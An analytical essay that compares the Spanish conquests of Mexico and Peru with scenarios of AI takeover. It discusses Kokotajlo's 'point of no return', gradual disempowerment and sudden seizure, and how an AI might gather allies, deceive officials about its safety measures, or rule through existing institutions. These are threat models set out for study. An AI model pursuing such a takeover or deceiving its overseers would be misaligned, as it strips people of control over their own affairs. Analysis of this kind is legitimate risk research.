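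Kokotajlo generalizes this in a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*. He argues that a takeover is mostly a matter of persuading people to obey. Contrary to what many people assume, an AI that starts in a laboratory, with little money and no army, would therefore not need godlike technology to defeat everyone else. The invader starts small, looks like a better bet than the rival claimants, and uses the allies it gains from each victory in the next battle. He imagines people with AI advisers defeating people without them, until the advisers are the real rulers.

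### Disease, allies and thin control

Readers of the essay objected that disease explained much of the conquistadors' success. Smallpox spread through Mexico before the final siege of Tenochtitlan, and the Inca Empire was suffering from a plague and a civil war when Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo at first limited his claim to "times of chaos & disruption", then withdrew the limit after reading three long histories. Afonso had no help from plague or civil war, but he only wanted ports, which are much easier to hold than an empire. Both empires in the essay fell during epidemics, so Kokotajlo should have kept the limit. The limit may not weaken the analogy much, since a period of rapid AI progress could be chaotic too.

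Kokotajlo accepts the point about native allies, and in the discussion after his talk he put their share of Cortés's army at 98 per cent. Other writers on AI leave them out. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests that a country with sole possession of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, "might be as overwhelming as the Conquistadors were to the Aztecs". But the Aztecs drove the conquistadors out of Tenochtitlan in 1520, and the army that returned to besiege the city was overwhelming because native allies made up nearly all of it.

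The objection about control is harder to answer. After two years, most people in Mexico still took their orders from native lords, so it seems wrong to say that Cortés ruled the country.

Kokotajlo replied that thin control did not matter for his purpose, because he wanted to know how long the invaded had a realistic chance of expelling the invader. If that chance ended in year two, he counted them as conquered in year two, even if the worst consequences took a century to arrive. He asked readers to imagine someone in the Americas in 1492 who hears of strangers from across the sea, and to consider whether the conquest would be slow enough for people to study the invaders, copy their weapons and unite. He tentatively thought it would not.

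The Mapuche are a counterexample. They took up horses, changed how they fought and farmed, and kept their country until 1883. His answer fits the Aztecs better, since less than two years passed between Moctezuma's capture and the fall of Tenochtitlan.

### The point of no return

Kokotajlo, in *The date of AI Takeover*, calls the end of this window the *point of no return*. He defines it as the day when people trying to reduce AI risk can no longer reduce it significantly, though he allows that their influence might fade over several years. This point could come years before any AI holds political power. For example, a laboratory might have a superhuman system safely contained, but nobody knows how to make such systems share human goals, and competitors who cannot be persuaded of the danger are about to release their own. Or AI persuasion tools might damage public debate so badly that no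 government would take a warning seriously.

On this view, economic statistics may give no warning of a takeover. Kokotajlo points out in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* that European powers dominated the world's oceans by 1700, long before world economic growth accelerated. He thinks it was by then already very hard for anyone else to change the outcome. An AI might only need to neutralise its opponents, for instance by helping to convince officials that its safety measures had worked.

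A critic objected that no such date exists until somebody specifies the available means. Suppose a ball falls from 100 metres and lands after about four and a half seconds. A net that can stop it at speeds of up to 19.6 metres a second will work for the first two seconds, and a net that can stop it at twice that speed will work for the first four. The ball falls the same way in both cases, so its motion alone cannot determine when it becomes too late to stop it.

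Kokotajlo answered that his definition had always referred to a particular "we", with a certain amount of influence. The critic objected that influence over events is so complicated that no single date is likely to stand out, and that a pessimist should think most of the chances disappeared long ago. Kokotajlo replied that he measures the loss against the influence people have now, so earlier losses do not count.

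The critic is right that the date depends on assumptions, but it is still useful if whoever gives it also names the group and its means. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar position. It defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On that definition, one group can be in control while another has lost it, and a group can lose control of small matters while keeping it over larger ones. The reverse happened in Tlaxcala, whose people had a favoured status under the Spanish after 1521 but lost any say in who ruled central Mexico.

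### Mexico in 1520 and Peru in 1536

The Aztec uprising of 1520 and Manco Inca's of 1536 show how much the date of a conquest can shift. After the Aztecs expelled Cortés, he and the other survivors took shelter in Tlaxcala. The last column of the table is a judgement about what might have happened.

| Who might have acted | What they had to do | When it became too late |
|---|---|---|
| The Aztecs, with their own army | Destroy Cortés's force before it reached Tlaxcala | Mid-1520 |
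| The Tlaxcalans and Cortés's other allies | Turn on the Spanish | After 1522, and by 1541 |
| Manco, with his own army | Take Cusco before Diego de Almagro's army returned from Chile | Early 1537 |
| Manco, with the Andean peoples who in fact helped the Spanish | Take Cusco, then attack while the Spanish fought one another | Perhaps 1548 |
| The Incas of Vilcabamba | Keep their own small state independent | 1572 |
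| Any native coalition without ships | Keep out every later Spanish expedition | Perhaps before the first landing |

For Mexico, the date moves by up to two decades if Cortés's allies count among those who could have resisted. They could have destroyed his force, but for most of that time they did not want to. In the last row, beating Cortés or Pizarro would not have been enough, because other Spanish forces could follow. One about twice the size of Cortés's original force landed in Mexico in 1520 just to arrest him.

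Kokotajlo is therefore right that a slow pacification can hide an early defeat, but Peru is an awkward example for him. Three and a half years after Atahualpa's capture, the Spanish in Cusco were close to destruction. Their control was so weak that the ruler they had installed could raise the country against them, and while it stayed weak, the Inca still had a chance to reverse their defeat.

### Sudden and gradual scenarios

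*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) divides accounts of AI catastrophe into decisive and accumulative ones. In the best-known decisive account, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an extremely capable system with almost any goal, even making paperclips, would have reason to gather resources and prevent people from switching it off. If it were powerful enough, it could kill everyone as a step towards its goal. Toby Ord, another philosopher, describes an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event".

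*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, belong in the same group. A respondent to a survey by the Imagining the Digital Future Center cites both as descriptions of how humanity could die out quickly. The respondent, who had also worked on the main gradual account, thought either route was possible.

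*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) says that people who argue an AI takeover would be sudden seldom explain how it would physically happen. They mostly argue that catastrophe would follow by default once a superintelligence existed. This leaves out most of the work of gaining control, which took conquerors decades.

The gradual account needs no rebellious machine. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, start from the claim that economies and governments serve people fairly well because they depend on people. The process would run roughly as follows:

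1. Companies and governments replace workers with AI because their competitors are doing so.
2. Governments get more of their revenue from AI profits and less from wages. Like states that live on oil money, they have less reason to listen to their citizens.
3. AI takes over policing, surveillance and fighting, so rulers no longer depend on human soldiers and officials who might refuse an order.
4. Companies use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes the change harder to stop.

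At the end of this process, people might still be rich but have little influence, or they might be unable to afford food and land. Kasirzadeh's accumulative account ends more abruptly. In it, smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption weaken society until a modest shock causes an irreversible collapse.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both gradual accounts treat people as onlookers, describing feedback that makes each problem worse but very little that slows it down. He expects people to resist with strikes, political movements and perhaps violence, and mentions the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812. Hunger strikes, strikes in the creative industries and attempts to sabotage AI models by corrupting their training data have already begun, but he accepts that this resistance is too small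 to stop AI from spreading. He also expects a bloc of "AI-loyalists" whose incomes depend on the technology. Fear of advanced AI could itself disrupt society enough to change or stop AI development, an outcome he calls a *social singularity*.

The conquests support about half of this criticism. People nearly always resisted, and some of the largest risings came years after the seizure, when the conqueror thought the matter settled. But resistance more often delayed conquerors than removed them, partly because other local people fought on the conqueror's side, as the Tlaxcalans did for the Spanish. Jedlička's loyalists would have the same role. Kulveit and colleagues also do address revolt. They argue that a state with good enough AI could predict unrest and stop it early, which no sixteenth-century viceroy could do.

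### Two speeds

"Fast" and "gradual" can each describe either seizure or consolidation. In an AI takeover, seizure would mean gaining command of the forces, money and officials that a conqueror would have gained by capturing a capital or ruler. Consolidation would mean extending that command until no group can refuse or reverse it. The table classifies each scenario, and two conquests, by the speed of seizure and the speed of consolidation.

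| | Fast consolidation | Slow consolidation |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast seizure** | Bostrom; *AI 2027*; Yudkowsky and Soares | Peru, 1532–72; Kokotajlo's small AI that gathers allies |
| **Slow seizure** | The Taliban's return to Kabul, 2021; Kasirzadeh's collapse after a long build-up | Kulveit and colleagues |

Kasirzadeh's scenario fits least well, because a collapse may leave nobody in command. The Taliban are in the bottom row because they took the capital last, after spending well over a decade gaining control of the countryside. An AI that already ran most offices and factories could likewise take formal power last, when it had little left to conquer.

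Peru belongs in the top-right cell, though it is often cited in support of scenarios in the top-left one. The Spanish took about three years to gain control of even the small K'iche' kingdom in Guatemala, and William took about five to gain control of England. The conquests are good evidence that a seizure can be fast, but anyone who expects the whole takeover to be fast has to explain why the usual causes of delay would not apply.

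### Whether the old obstacles would slow an AI

*Garrisons.* At the ratio of 20 security personnel per 1,000 inhabitants that Quinlivan popularized, policing eight billion people would take 160 million personnel. Copying software costs far less than training recruits, so an AI with enough computers could have as many clerks, analysts and tax inspectors as it needed. But software on a server can't stand at a checkpoint or arrest anyone. Until there are robots in very large numbers, an AI would need human police and soldiers, and like Pizarro, it would be short of them.

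An AI that could watch cameras and read messages in every language could tell fighters from civilians much more easily than a garrison could. People could avoid this surveillance by meeting in person and writing on paper, but that would make it harder for them to organise across a country. Of all the causes of delay, AI would probably reduce the lack of information most.

*Lost authority to surrender.* No ruler can surrender on behalf of the whole world. Like Pizarro after Atahualpa's death, an AI that destroyed governments would face many separate groups of resisters and nobody who could order them all to stop. It would do better to leave governments in office and work through them. But those governments would have to trust its promises, and they would have little reason to if it had gained power by deceiving people.

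*Hierarchy.* The world as a whole resembles the Maya of Yucatán in having many polities that each decide for themselves, but most individual countries have central tax offices, registers and chains of command. The French discarded similar institutions in Algiers and spent years rebuilding them. An AI that already ran a country's institutions would inherit them in working order, which is a strong reason to expect the gradual route to end in firmer control than a sudden attack from outside. Chin compares sudden loss of control to the Chilean coup of 1973, in which the army overthrew an elected president and began 17 years of military rule. For an AI that a government already depends on, the coup is a closer parallel than Cajamarca because the plotters already commanded the state's forces.

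*Distance.* An order can now cross the world in under a second, but chip factories, mines and power stations stay where they are. People in remote places with few machines would be the hardest to reach. How much they matter depends on what the AI wants. Spain lived beside Vilcabamba for 35 years because it could get most of what it wanted without going there. An AI that wanted to rule industrial society could likewise ignore a few million people in forests and mountains, but one that wanted to kill everyone would have to reach them.

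In 2025, RAND examined that second aim in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. According to a passage quoted by The Sociable, the researchers looked at nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and geoengineering, and found extinction implausible unless somebody deliberately sought it. Even then the attacker "would need to overcome significant constraints", one of which is that some communities would survive. The researchers note that a pathogen might not have to stay more than 99 per cent lethal if the attacker also launched nuclear weapons at the places where people were still living. A RAND scientist argues in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that killing everyone would not be easy. These findings are about extinction, but a conqueror can win with most of the losing side alive, as nearly all of them did.

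Pizarro and Almagro went to war over Cusco, and the Spanish civil wars gave Vilcabamba extra years but did not save it. Copies of one AI system might not fight each other, but nobody has shown that they would share goals once they were doing different jobs for different owners. Kokotajlo does not think that division among AIs would save anyone, since European empires conquered much of the world while fighting one another. Rivalry between governments might matter more, and earlier. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect states to sabotage a competitor's bid for AI dominance with cyberattacks or strikes on data centres, which would prevent a seizure of power rather than prolong its consolidation.

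AI systems would also depend on industry that people run, but the conquests suggest that workers' ability to cut the power would not guarantee safety. The Spanish in Mexico depended on native farmers for food, so they ruled indirectly. In occupied Europe, Liberman found, most workers kept the factories running. Dependence gives a conqueror a reason to keep people alive and fairly content, but people can use it to expel him only if enough of them stop work at once. Few earlier conquerors could ever do without the people they had conquered, but AI systems could if robots were able to maintain the power stations and build more robots.

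### What an analogy can prove

A single good case can refute a claim that something never happens. Cortés's conquest shows that a force can bring down an empire without overwhelming technology, if his allies are counted as part of his force. The conquest of Peru shows that a takeover can start fast and finish slowly. In Algeria, French indecision gave Algerians about ten years to organise, and France still conquered the country. That is a warning for people who find gradual AI takeover less worrying because it leaves time to respond.

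These cases can't show how likely a small force is to take a large country, however many we collect. Estimating that would require a list of every attempt, and famous conquests are a biased sample. When asked about failures, Kokotajlo guessed that half a dozen to a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. He also wrote that his cases do not prove anything about AI, and in a later essay he warned against relying heavily on such analogies.

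The length of a conquest also does not predict how long an AI takeover would take. Vilcabamba survived for almost forty years after Cajamarca because of its forests, Spanish civil wars and governors who preferred to pay rather than fight. An estimate for AI has to start with the equivalents of those conditions, such as how many robots exist, who can switch off the data centres, and how many people would want to switch them off.
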